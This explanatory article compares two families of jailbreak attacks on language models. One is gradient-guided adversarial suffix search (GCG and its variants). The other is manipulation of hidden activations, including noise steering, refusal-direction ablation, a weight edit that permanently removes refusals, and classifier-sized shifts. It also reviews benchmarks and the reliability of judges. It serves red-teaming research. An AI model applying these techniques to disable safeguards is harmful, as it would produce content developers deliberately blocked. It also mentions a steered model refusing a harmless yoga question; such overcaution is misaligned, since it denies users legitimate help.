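# Suffix attacks such as GCG and attacks on hidden activations: two ways of jailbreaking language models compared

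## What is a jailbreak, and where in a model can an attack act?

A jailbreak is an attack that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Early jailbreaks were prompts that people wrote by hand, often role-play scenes. Researchers have since automated attacks on both the prompt and the model's internal activations. A suffix attack searches for a string of tokens, the small units of text a model processes, and appends it to the request. An activation attack leaves the text unchanged and alters the vectors of numbers the model computes from it.

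Jailbreaks still work on current models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven known prompting techniques on eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The share of safe responses fell by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

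Maple and colleagues define a jailbreak as a kind of prompt. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also does so, describing jailbreaking as a search for a sequence of tokens for which a judge, given the model's response and the harmful goal, returns "true". Taken strictly, this definition excludes attacks on a model's internals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls such an attack a jailbreak, and comparing the two kinds of attack requires this wider sense.

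### From a request to a reply

When a user types "Write a phishing email" into a chat service, software places those words in a chat template before the model receives them. The template usually holds a system prompt with the operator's general instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Users of an ordinary chat service control only their own text, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

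A program called a tokenizer then cuts the whole string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries or more. Each token is in effect an integer, the number of its row in a large table. The row holds the token's embedding, a vector that is a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. Training sets these numbers, and they stay the same wherever the token occurs.

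From this point the model works on vectors only. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention step combines information from this position and all earlier ones and adds the result, which is how the word "phishing" can affect what the model computes several tokens later. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then adds a vector that depends on this position alone. For position *i*, Arditi and colleagues write the two steps of a layer in this way, leaving out some details such as normalization:

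x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer contributes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Researchers who test attacks often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so that the same input yields the same reply.

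### Refusal training, loss and gradient

After its first round of training, on very large amounts of text, a language model simply continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it, that is, they train it further on a smaller set of selected examples or on human judgments about which of two replies is better. Part of fine-tuning is refusal training, which teaches the model to follow harmless instructions and decline harmful ones. After this training, the model is much more likely to begin its reply to the phishing request with an opening such as "I'm sorry" than with "Sure".

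*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes defenses inside the model from defenses around it, such as filters that screen its input or output. Suffix attacks and activation attacks both target the refusal behavior the model learned in training, so a separate filter may still block the harmful reply after either attack has succeeded.

All of this training relies on a loss and its gradient, and so do most of the attacks. A loss is one number that measures how far the model's output is from some desired output. When the desired output is a particular piece of text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that text:

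L = −log p(target text | input)

The probability of a text of several tokens is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the target, and about 4.6 if the chance is one in a hundred. The gradient has one entry for every number that can be changed, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number moved slightly. Training changes the model's weights, the parameters it applies to every input, in many small steps against the gradient.

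An attacker can use the same gradient method but keep the weights fixed and change the input or the activations instead. The target becomes the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is".

How well this works depends on what the attacker changes. A vector can take a gradient step directly. If *e* is a vector of free numbers, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and α a small step size, the attacker replaces *e* with

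e − α∇L

and the loss goes down, provided that the step is small enough. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attack input embeddings with a variant that keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so that every number moves by the same amount. They tried several kinds of gradient step and found this one the most stable.

An attacker can't change a token by a small amount. A vocabulary has no entry 4,017.3, and entry 4,018 may be a word unrelated to entry 4,017. Shifting the token's embedding slightly doesn't help, because the new vector generally matches no token, so nobody can type it even though the model can process it. The gradient hints at which replacement tokens might lower the loss, but the hint is unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Greedy Coordinate Gradient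 (GCG), the suffix algorithm that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, therefore uses gradients only to choose which tokens to try. Zou and colleagues write that some earlier researchers had reported that automatic search could not produce reliable attacks on language models, and attribute this largely to tokens being discrete.

### Three points of entry

An attacker can change the tokens, the input embeddings or the activations at later layers. Finding an attack requires different access to the model than applying it.

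| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Access needed to apply the attack | Access needed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The text of the prompt | Any text box or programming interface | For a gradient search, white-box access to the target or to a substitute model |
| Input embeddings | The vectors that enter the first layer | A copy of the model that accepts vectors as input | White-box access |
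| Later activations | The residual stream at one or more layers | Control over the model's computation, or over its weights | White-box access, though some methods need no gradients |

White-box access means access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send and receive text. The public leaderboard of Chao and colleagues also has a level in between, for interfaces that also return the probabilities of output tokens.

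Only the attack in the first row of the table requires more access to find than to apply. Once someone has found a suffix on a model they control, they can paste it as ordinary text into a commercial service whose weights they have never seen. Whether it works there has to be tested. Changed embeddings and activations can't be carried over this way because, as Schwinn and colleagues note, commercial interfaces mostly accept only natural language. They focus on open-weight models, which an attacker can run on their own hardware without going through a provider.

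Arditi and colleagues observe that an attacker with full access to a model can leave out the system prompt, including any safety instructions in it. Such an attacker can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. These are alternatives to an activation attack, and a remote user does not have them.

Some authors use "embedding" only for the vectors that enter the first layer, while others use it for activations at any depth. Schwinn and colleagues mostly mean the former, but they also include among their embedding space attacks a "multi-layer attack", which decodes text from the hidden states of intermediate layers. Below, "embedding" always means an input embedding. An embedding attack replaces token embeddings at the first layer with freely chosen vectors, which many papers call a soft prompt. It counts as a special case of an activation attack, which may change the vectors at any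 layer.

### Benchmarks, success rates and judges

Most of the numbers used to compare these attacks come from four sets of harmful requests. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings that a model is meant to reproduce exactly. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only, and a standard procedure for running and scoring attacks. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so testers can also check whether a defended model refuses too much. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests with factually checkable answers and a scoring method that measures how useful a response would be to the attacker.

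The collections of harmful requests overlap, so results on two of them are not fully independent. JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. AdvBench is also repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts (the published total is 500). Many researchers now use a subset of 50 without the near-duplicates.

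Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. One type of judge searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts every response without them as a success. The other is a model, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with written grading instructions.

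Phrase matching takes little compute but is inaccurate. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 responses. The phrase matcher agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and marked 64.2% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, suitably prompted, agreed with them 90.7% of the time. GCG's measured ASR depends heavily on the judge. For 50 AdvBench requests to Vicuna-7B, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 90% with phrase matching, 36% with a trained classifier and 34% with a language model that followed the StrongREJECT criteria.

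*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four model judges with human labels for 6,642 responses, most of them from attacked models, and finds the judges on average only slightly better than chance. This result differs from the 90.7% partly because the human labelers saw only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge classifies correctly. The finding still weakens any claim based on a small difference between two success rates, because the judges' errors are concentrated in the responses that attackers report as successes.

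Judges also differ in what they count as success. Under the HarmBench criteria, a response succeeds if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if, for example, the code it writes would not run. The StrongREJECT score is zero for a refusal. Otherwise, it is the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the response is and one for how convincing it is. An attack that stops the refusal but garbles the answer can therefore score well by phrase matching and poorly by StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past refusal training tend to make the model less capable. Arditi and colleagues accordingly report two scores for their interventions on activations, one from matching refusal phrases and one from a safety classifier.

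Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it validly. They restrict their analysis to attacks through prompts because attacks through a model's weights need a different set-up. If a suffix attack and an activation attack had equal rates on HarmBench, they would be equally good at ending refusals under that benchmark's rules. We could infer little from this about how dangerous they are in practice, because the suffix attack may need only a text box, while the activation attack needs access to the model itself.

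The same attack can have different success rates depending on how it is tested. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could shift an ASR based on phrase matching by up to 30%. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and sampled 100 responses to each. Phrase matching counted at least one success for all 50 requests, and the language-model judge still did so for half of them.

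## How does GCG search for a suffix?

GCG starts from a placeholder suffix and replaces one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen affirmative phrase. Zou and colleagues built it from parts that earlier researchers had used in similar forms, and they credit its success to how they combined these parts.

### The objective

If the request is "Write a phishing email", the target is an opening for the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is a phishing email". GCG searches for suffix tokens that minimize the loss L, the negative log-probability of this opening given the whole input. It does not change the request or the chat template.

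Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not targeting the harmful answer itself. A request has many acceptable answers, and some may be far more probable under the model than the one the attacker wrote down. A complete answer also fits only one request, whereas they wanted a suffix that works on many. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, add that in practice the attacker does not know the exact answer in advance.

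An opening is often enough because the model computes each new token from everything before it, including its own reply so far. After "Sure, here is a phishing email:", the email is usually a more probable continuation than an apology. A target of just "Sure" would be too short, because a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word likely. Zou and colleagues therefore use a target that repeats the content of the request.

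A low loss does not guarantee a harmful reply. Xu and colleagues describe replies that open as targeted and then turn into a refusal, and others in which the model announces a dangerous function but writes harmless code for it. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the loss can also stay above zero for a request on which the attack already succeeds, so the search keeps working on that request unnecessarily. *ECHO* (2026) lists a family of later attacks that share this weakness because they reward signs of compliance in particular tokens. Its method instead ranks prompts by the harmfulness of the complete reply.

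### One iteration

The ideal procedure would try every possible single-token swap and keep the best. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 20-token suffix, this would take about two million runs of the model for one change. GCG uses the gradient to reduce the number of runs.

To take a gradient with respect to a token, GCG represents the token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, this multiplication has a gradient, while looking up the same row in the table does not. A single backward pass through the model then gives one gradient value for every vocabulary token at every suffix position.

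Xu and colleagues spell out what these numbers mean. Let e be the embedding now at some position, e_v the embedding of a candidate token v, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to e. The entry for v is the dot product ∇L · e_v, and the estimated loss after the swap is

L(after) ≈ L(now) + ∇L · (e_v − e)

The term ∇L · e is the same for all candidates at that position, so the most negative entry marks the largest predicted drop.

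At each position, GCG shortlists the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries. It then creates B candidate suffixes, each by picking a random position in the current suffix and replacing its token with a random one from that position's list. GCG runs the model on every candidate to get its exact loss, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. GCG then computes a new gradient and repeats these steps for a fixed number of iterations. The published algorithm doesn't compare the new suffix with the one it replaces, so the loss can go up from one iteration to the next.

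### Why the gradient only supplies a shortlist

The estimate above is a straight-line extrapolation, and over the distance between two tokens' embeddings the loss can curve away from the line.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. The vocabulary has four words (lamp, river, seven, quiet), and the suffix has two positions. The current suffix, "lamp river", has a loss of 3.0, so the model would produce the target opening about 5% of the time. Six single-word swaps are possible. GCG shortlists two words per position and draws three of the resulting four swaps to test.

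| Suffix after the swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | Exact loss | What GCG does |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven river | 1.4 | 3.3 | Shortlists and tests it |
| lamp seven | 2.0 | 2.6 | Shortlists and tests it |
| quiet river | 2.2 | 2.1 | Shortlists, tests and keeps it |
| river river | 2.5 | 1.8 | Leaves it off the shortlist |
| lamp quiet | 2.7 | 2.9 | Shortlists it but does not draw it |
| lamp lamp | 3.4 | 3.5 | Leaves it off the shortlist |

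An algorithm that relied on the gradient alone would move to "seven river", which would lower the probability of the target. GCG runs exact tests on its candidates and moves to "quiet river", which raises the probability to about 12%. It misses the best swap, "river river", because the gradient ranked it third at its position, so it wasn't shortlisted and GCG never tested it.

Xu and colleagues identify one systematic source of such errors. The dot product for a swap increases with both the distance the swap covers and its alignment with the direction of falling loss. A token with a distant embedding can therefore outrank a closer one that is better aligned.

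Cardoso and colleagues measured how noisy the ranking is on a related task, in which GCG searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model Gemma 2 2B. Swaps that improved the prompt came almost evenly from all ranks of the shortlist, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The gradient therefore helped somewhat in finding the rare large gains, but it gave many helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, too low a score.

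Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, are more skeptical. They studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and compared GCG with a version that picked candidate swaps at random. Both versions used the same number of steps and candidates, and both computed each candidate's exact loss. Over 50 examples, the average difference in the best loss was close to zero, and large differences on single runs disappeared once the team averaged over several starting points.

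Some evidence suggests that the gradient does help. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design new attack algorithms, also compares 33 published methods at equal compute. Each method tries to make a model output a random string of ten tokens, and is scored by its mean loss over five models. GCG reached a loss of 4.43, while all four methods that the study classes as gradient-free stayed above 10. But these methods differ from GCG in more than the missing gradient, and some were tested without components designed for jailbreaking. The experiment by Pandya and colleagues does isolate the gradient, but it uses only one short target, the word "Hacked". The gradient probably helps more on some targets than on others.

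Because GCG tests candidates exactly, it can work even with a poor gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) exploits this by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

### One suffix for many requests

The procedure so far produces a suffix for one request. For a universal attack, Zou and colleagues optimize a single suffix on several requests, each with its own target opening. They add up the gradients to build the shortlists and add up the losses to choose the best candidate. Before adding the gradients, they clip each one to length one so that no single request dominates the shortlists.

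GCG starts with only the first request and adds the next one to the sum each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimizing on all the requests from the start. The sum can also run over several models if they share a tokenizer, so that each entry number stands for the same token in all of them. Zou and colleagues used this option to attack models they had no access to.

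Xiao and colleagues point out a drawback of summing the losses across requests. The loss on an easy request rarely reaches zero, so the search can keep lowering it without making progress on the hard requests, even though only progress on those would raise the success rate.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, against three older methods. AutoPrompt is GCG's direct predecessor. PEZ and GBDA use continuous relaxation, meaning they search over continuous values instead of tokens and then convert the result to tokens. All three ran with the same number of adjustable tokens and steps as GCG. The table gives success rates in percent, with Vicuna first and Llama 2 second.

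| Method | Exact harmful string | Harmful request, own suffix | New requests, universal suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| PEZ | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 / 3 | 95 / 45 | 98 / 35 |
| GCG | 88 / 57 | 99 / 56 | 98 / 84 |

The first two columns are each based on 100 cases per model. For the third, Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

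GCG's best-known results are on Vicuna, where it succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests and made the model reproduce 88 of 100 given strings word for word. On the exact strings, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time, and PEZ and GBDA never did. On the ordinary harmful requests, AutoPrompt was almost as good as GCG. GCG's lead was larger on harder tasks, such as reproducing exact strings or finding a universal suffix for Llama 2, which resisted all four methods better than Vicuna did.

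The string results are also more reliable, because a computer can check them by comparing two texts. For the requests, Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. Deciding this sometimes took human judgment, and a stricter judge might have counted fewer successes.

GCG differs only slightly from the method that *AutoPrompt* (2020) introduced for drawing knowledge out of language models with automatically written prompts. Both use the same first-order estimate and the same kind of shortlist, but AutoPrompt picks one position before each step and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. If the chosen position has no good replacement, AutoPrompt wastes the step. In the toy example, an AutoPrompt step at the second position could at best reach "lamp seven", with a loss of 2.6, while a swap at the first position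 would have given a loss of 2.1.

The random-string test in *Claudini* confirms GCG's advantage on newer models. AutoPrompt's mean loss there was 9.24, about twice GCG's. GBDA and PEZ again did badly, at 11.0 and 11.2. Continuous relaxation does not always do badly, however, since two later methods of that type, PGD and ADC, scored 4.44 and 4.47, about the same as GCG.

### Changes since 2023

Researchers have published dozens of GCG variants. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) places many of them in two groups. Variants in the first group are meant to make the search faster or more successful. They include Momentum-GCG, which smooths the gradient over successive steps, MAGIC, which changes several positions at once, and AttnGCG, which also manipulates the model's attention. Variants in the second group extend GCG to settings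 without white-box access. AmpleGCG, for example, trains a generator on successful suffixes so it can produce new ones without a search. A few variants borrow from activation attacks. According to *ECHO*, one called CRI picks better starting points for GCG along "compliance directions" in activation space.

*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tests whether every token in the suffix is necessary. It gives each position a mask, a learnable number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the token's embedding. It also adds a penalty on the average mask to the loss, which pushes a mask towards 0 unless its token helps the attack. The method deletes tokens whose masks fall below a threshold and restores them if the loss rises.

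Averaged over three models, this shortened 20-token suffixes by 4.1%, or less than one token, and 30-token suffixes by 7.5%, although in one case it cut 30 tokens to 18. The average success rate stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones, and the search took about 17% less time. Mu and colleagues used only 50 requests and a keyword judge, so a three-point change could easily be due to chance. The more useful finding is that nearly every token in a GCG suffix contributes to the attack.

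Xiao and colleagues changed how the search allocates its steps. GCG follows a single path, which depends partly on the random draws at each iteration. Suppose that in the toy example the suffix "seven seven" had a loss of 0.6. That suffix is two swaps away from "quiet river". If the draw had not included "quiet river", GCG would have moved to "lamp seven", which is worse than "quiet river" but only one swap away from the much better "seven seven". Cardoso and colleagues also found that luck mattered in their experiments, where GCG runs from the same starting prompt often ended with quite different results.

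Xiao and colleagues' method, BOSS, therefore runs several short searches with different random draws, continues only the most promising suffixes, and picks the final one from all the end points. It ranks suffixes by their average loss, their loss on the hardest requests, and the share of requests whose loss is already low. BOSS raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7% with one suffix optimized on 20 HarmBench requests and tested on 200. Using the new ranking only to decide which searches to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only for the final choice gave 65.2%, so much of the gain comes from better selection, not just from running several searches.

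BOSS also cut the search time from 471 to 195 minutes, with the same total number of updates as plain GCG. The success rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the template of Xiao and colleagues puts the optimized tokens before the request and also instructs the model how to begin its reply.

Variants are hard to compare across papers for similar reasons. I-GCG uses more varied target openings and updates several positions together. In tests by Xu and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it had a 100% success rate, compared with 54% for GCG. Their own TAO-Attack also reached 100%, so that benchmark can't show which of the two is stronger. Xiao and colleagues got only 29.8% with I-GCG on the same model, but they used one suffix for all the requests and took the requests and classifier from HarmBench.

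Tan and colleagues tried a different way to get the search off bad paths. Their method, T-GCG, picks tokens and suffixes partly at random, favoring better ones, so it sometimes accepts a slightly higher loss. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% as measured by phrase matching, but made no clear difference when GPT-4o judged the replies. They also tested plain GCG with a small search budget on three models. As judged by GPT-4o, it succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% to the Llama model and 4.0% to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is larger and newer. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size. But the three models come from different developers, and differences in safety training could explain the decline just as well.

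Some of the reported progress may come from careful tuning. TAO-Attack has a new shortlist rule that first selects swaps pointing in the right direction and only then considers their length. *Claudini* tested this rule without the method's other additions and found that the rule lowered the mean loss from GCG's 4.43 to 3.26. Ordinary GCG also reached 3.26 after an automatic search for better settings. The AI agents designed algorithms that lowered the loss to 1.85, mostly by recombining and tuning published methods. The strongest of these algorithms build on ADC, one of the continuous relaxations, rather than on GCG's token swaps.

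## How are hidden activations changed to stop a refusal?

An attacker who can change a model's activations directly has to choose a change large enough to stop the refusal but not so large that the model produces gibberish.

Researchers find the change to the activations in different ways. Some run gradient descent on a loss. Others record activations for harmful and harmless requests and calculate the change from the difference. A few use a gradient only once, to choose a direction or rank candidates. One attack often works with random noise.

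The methods also differ in how they protect the quality of the model's answers. An attack is pointless if it garbles the answer to the harmful request. It can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks, which matters to an attacker who wants to keep using the modified model.

### Gradient descent on input vectors

The embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues is the closest relative of GCG. It has the same kind of target, and it places a few free vectors after the request, where GCG would put its suffix. If e stands for the embeddings of the request, e_adv for the added vectors and ‖ for joining the two, one step of the attack is

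e_adv ← e_adv − α · sign(∇L(e ‖ e_adv, target))

The attack computes the gradient only with respect to the added vectors and updates all of them at each step. Schwinn and colleagues did not limit how far the vectors could move because they wanted to see the model's worst possible behavior.

In the individual form of the attack, each request gets its own vectors. In the universal form, a single set of vectors minimizes the average loss over N requests:

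(1/N) · Σᵢ L(eᵢ ‖ e_adv, targetᵢ)

The main risk to quality is overfitting, where the vectors make the target opening very likely but disrupt the text that follows. Schwinn and colleagues therefore append vectors and leave the request's own embeddings unchanged. Some overfitting remained, as universal vectors from the last step of the search worked less well than those from earlier steps. On Vicuna, the universal attack's success rate also fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of added vectors grew.

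A test with factual answers gave a similar result. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, and asked it 55 questions about them. One universal vector recovered 25.5% of the answers, while twenty vectors recovered 16.4%.

Schwinn and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the replies, which is low when a model can easily predict each next token. For every model, perplexity was lower under attack. This is weak evidence of quality, because a repetitive reply is also easy to predict.

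Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) checked the quality of replies directly and got a worse result. In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, they had GPT-4 look for repetition, self-contradiction and vagueness in Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies under the embedding attack. It found such flaws in 62% of the replies on one set of 50 requests and 66% on another. They were comparing the attack with their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did.

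### Noise or one gradient step at a middle layer

An attacker can also add a vector to the residual stream at a later layer, leaving the input embeddings unchanged. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) add the vector at one layer at a time and call the method the activation steering attack (ASA). Before the model produces each token, ASA adds a vector δ′ to the current activation h at the chosen layer, and the later layers continue from the altered activation.

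In the simplest version, δ′ comes from random noise. ASA draws a vector δ of independent random numbers and rescales it so that its entries have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the entries of h:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

This rescaling protects the quality of the text. Gu and colleagues report that the model can produce degenerate output without it. They describe the perturbations as small, but δ′ is exactly as long as h, because the two vectors have the same number of entries, the same mean and the same standard deviation. If the entries of h average close to zero, adding a random vector of this length turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

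Even random noise added to the activations often stopped refusals. On 100 AdvBench requests, noise at the best single layer succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 41% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as judged by another language model. The headline rates of 89% and 96% count an attack as successful if it works at any layer, which gives the attacker about thirty attempts per request.

The second version of ASA replaces the noise with a gradient. It appends a harmful opening to the request and computes the gradient of the loss on that opening with respect to the activation at the chosen layer. It then keeps only the sign of each entry, rescales the result as before and adds it to the activation. This requires only one backward pass. At the best single layer, this version raised the success rates to 74% for the Qwen model and 82% for the Llama model.

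The reason for this improvement is not entirely clear. The published formula adds the sign of the gradient, but a small step in that direction would make the harmful opening less likely, so an attacker should subtract it. The gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of a step as long as the activation itself. Still, the results suggest that the model is unusually sensitive along this line. Gu and colleagues plotted the loss for one small model and found that it curved much more sharply along the gradient direction than along a random one.

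### The difference in means

Arditi and colleagues look for a direction that has the same effect on all harmful requests, and they find it without gradient descent. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and record the residual stream at the template tokens between the request and the reply. At these positions the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything. For each layer and each of these positions, they compute

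r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Averaging removes much of what varies between requests, such as topic and wording, and leaves mostly what separates the two groups. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, a candidate for the refusal direction.

This produces one candidate per layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues choose among them with 32 more requests of each kind. They prefer the candidate whose removal most reduces the odds that the reply starts with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The candidate must also meet three conditions:

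- Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it barely changes the next-token probabilities on harmless requests. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and the limit is 0.1.
- It comes from the first 80% of the layers. Closer to the output, a direction might only block the word "I" without affecting the decision to refuse.

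The condition on harmless requests is the method's main protection against side effects, and it applies before anyone uses the direction in an attack.

The chosen direction works both ways. Adding r at one layer makes a model refuse harmless requests, and one model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". To stop refusals, Arditi and colleagues use directional ablation, which removes the part of each activation x that lies along r̂:

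x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends in the direction r̂. Ablation sets this component to zero at every token position, after the attention step and after the MLP in every layer. It leaves the part of x perpendicular to r̂ unchanged.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. If the harmless mean is (−1, −1) and the harmful mean is (2, 3), then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation (3, 2) has a component of 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 2 = 3.4 along r̂. Ablation subtracts 3.4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, 2.72), which leaves (0.96, −0.72).

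### The same attack as a change to the weights

Ablation normally requires extra code that changes the activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues show that an attacker can get exactly the same effect by editing the weights once, which they call weight orthogonalization. The edit applies to every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, namely the embedding tables and the output matrices of the attention and MLP steps:

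W′ = W − r̂ (r̂ᵀ W)

This removes the r̂ component from each column of W, so the matrix's output no longer has a component in that direction. The edit also removes the r̂ component from any bias terms that these steps add.

To see why the two versions agree, let x be the stream before some step and W t what the step adds to it. Ablating the sum gives

(x + W t) − r̂ r̂ᵀ(x + W t) = (x − r̂ r̂ᵀ x) + W′ t

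If no earlier contribution has a component along r̂, then r̂ᵀ x = 0 and the right-hand side is x + W′ t, which is what the edited model computes. This condition holds at the embeddings, because the edit also covers them, and then at each later layer in turn.

A model edited by weight orthogonalization needs no special software or change to the prompt. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, but it requires examples of harmful answers, while orthogonalization needs only the requests.

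Arditi and colleagues tested the edit on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Scores on general benchmarks other than TruthfulQA fell by less than one point on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers topics close to those that models refuse, such as conspiracy theories. One of its questions is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited model offered possible reasons for the secrecy. The edit can therefore make a model less likely to contradict a user as well as less likely to refuse.

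Subtracting r at one layer also stops refusals, but it disrupts the model's predictions on harmless text more than ablation does. On harmless replies that Llama-3 8B had written itself, ablation raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount. Activations on harmless requests were already on the harmless side, so they end up far from anything the model normally computes.

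### A classifier that sets the size of the shift

Xu, Huang and colleagues calculate a separate shift for each activation. Their method, SCAV (Safety Concept Activation Vector), starts with a linear classifier at each layer that estimates how likely an activation e is to come from a malicious request:

P(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Xu, Huang and colleagues fit the weights w and the offset b by logistic regression on 140 malicious and 140 safe instructions. They then look for the smallest shift that brings P down to a chosen threshold P₀. If v is a direction of length one and ε the distance moved along it, the problem is

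minimize |ε| subject to P(e + εv) ≤ P₀

The solution needs no search. Moving by εv changes the classifier's input by ε(w · v), and this change is largest for a given distance when v points along w. The shortest route is therefore perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and its length follows from solving for the threshold:

v = w / ‖w‖

ε = (sigmoid⁻¹(P₀) − b − w · e) / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and sigmoid⁻¹ turns a probability back into the number that sigmoid maps to it. If P(e) is at or below the threshold, SCAV does not change the activation.

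Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and e = (3, 2), the same activation as before, and the threshold is 0.01%. Then w · e = 17, and adding b gives a classifier input of 12, so P(e) is above 99.99%. The threshold corresponds to an input of −9.21, so the input has to fall by 21.21. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the shift has length 21.21 / 5 ≈ 4.24. Shifting the activation by this length in the direction opposite to v = (0.6, 0.8) gives about (0.455, −1.394).

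In this example, w happens to point in the same direction as r in the previous one, so we can compare three interventions along the same line.

| Intervention | Harmful request at (3, 2) | Harmless request at (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting r | Moves by 5 to (0, −2) | Moves by 5 to (−4, −5) |
| Ablating r̂ | Moves by 3.4 to (0.96, −0.72) | Moves by 1.4 to (−0.16, 0.12) |
| SCAV | Moves by 4.24 to (0.455, −1.394) | Stays where it is |

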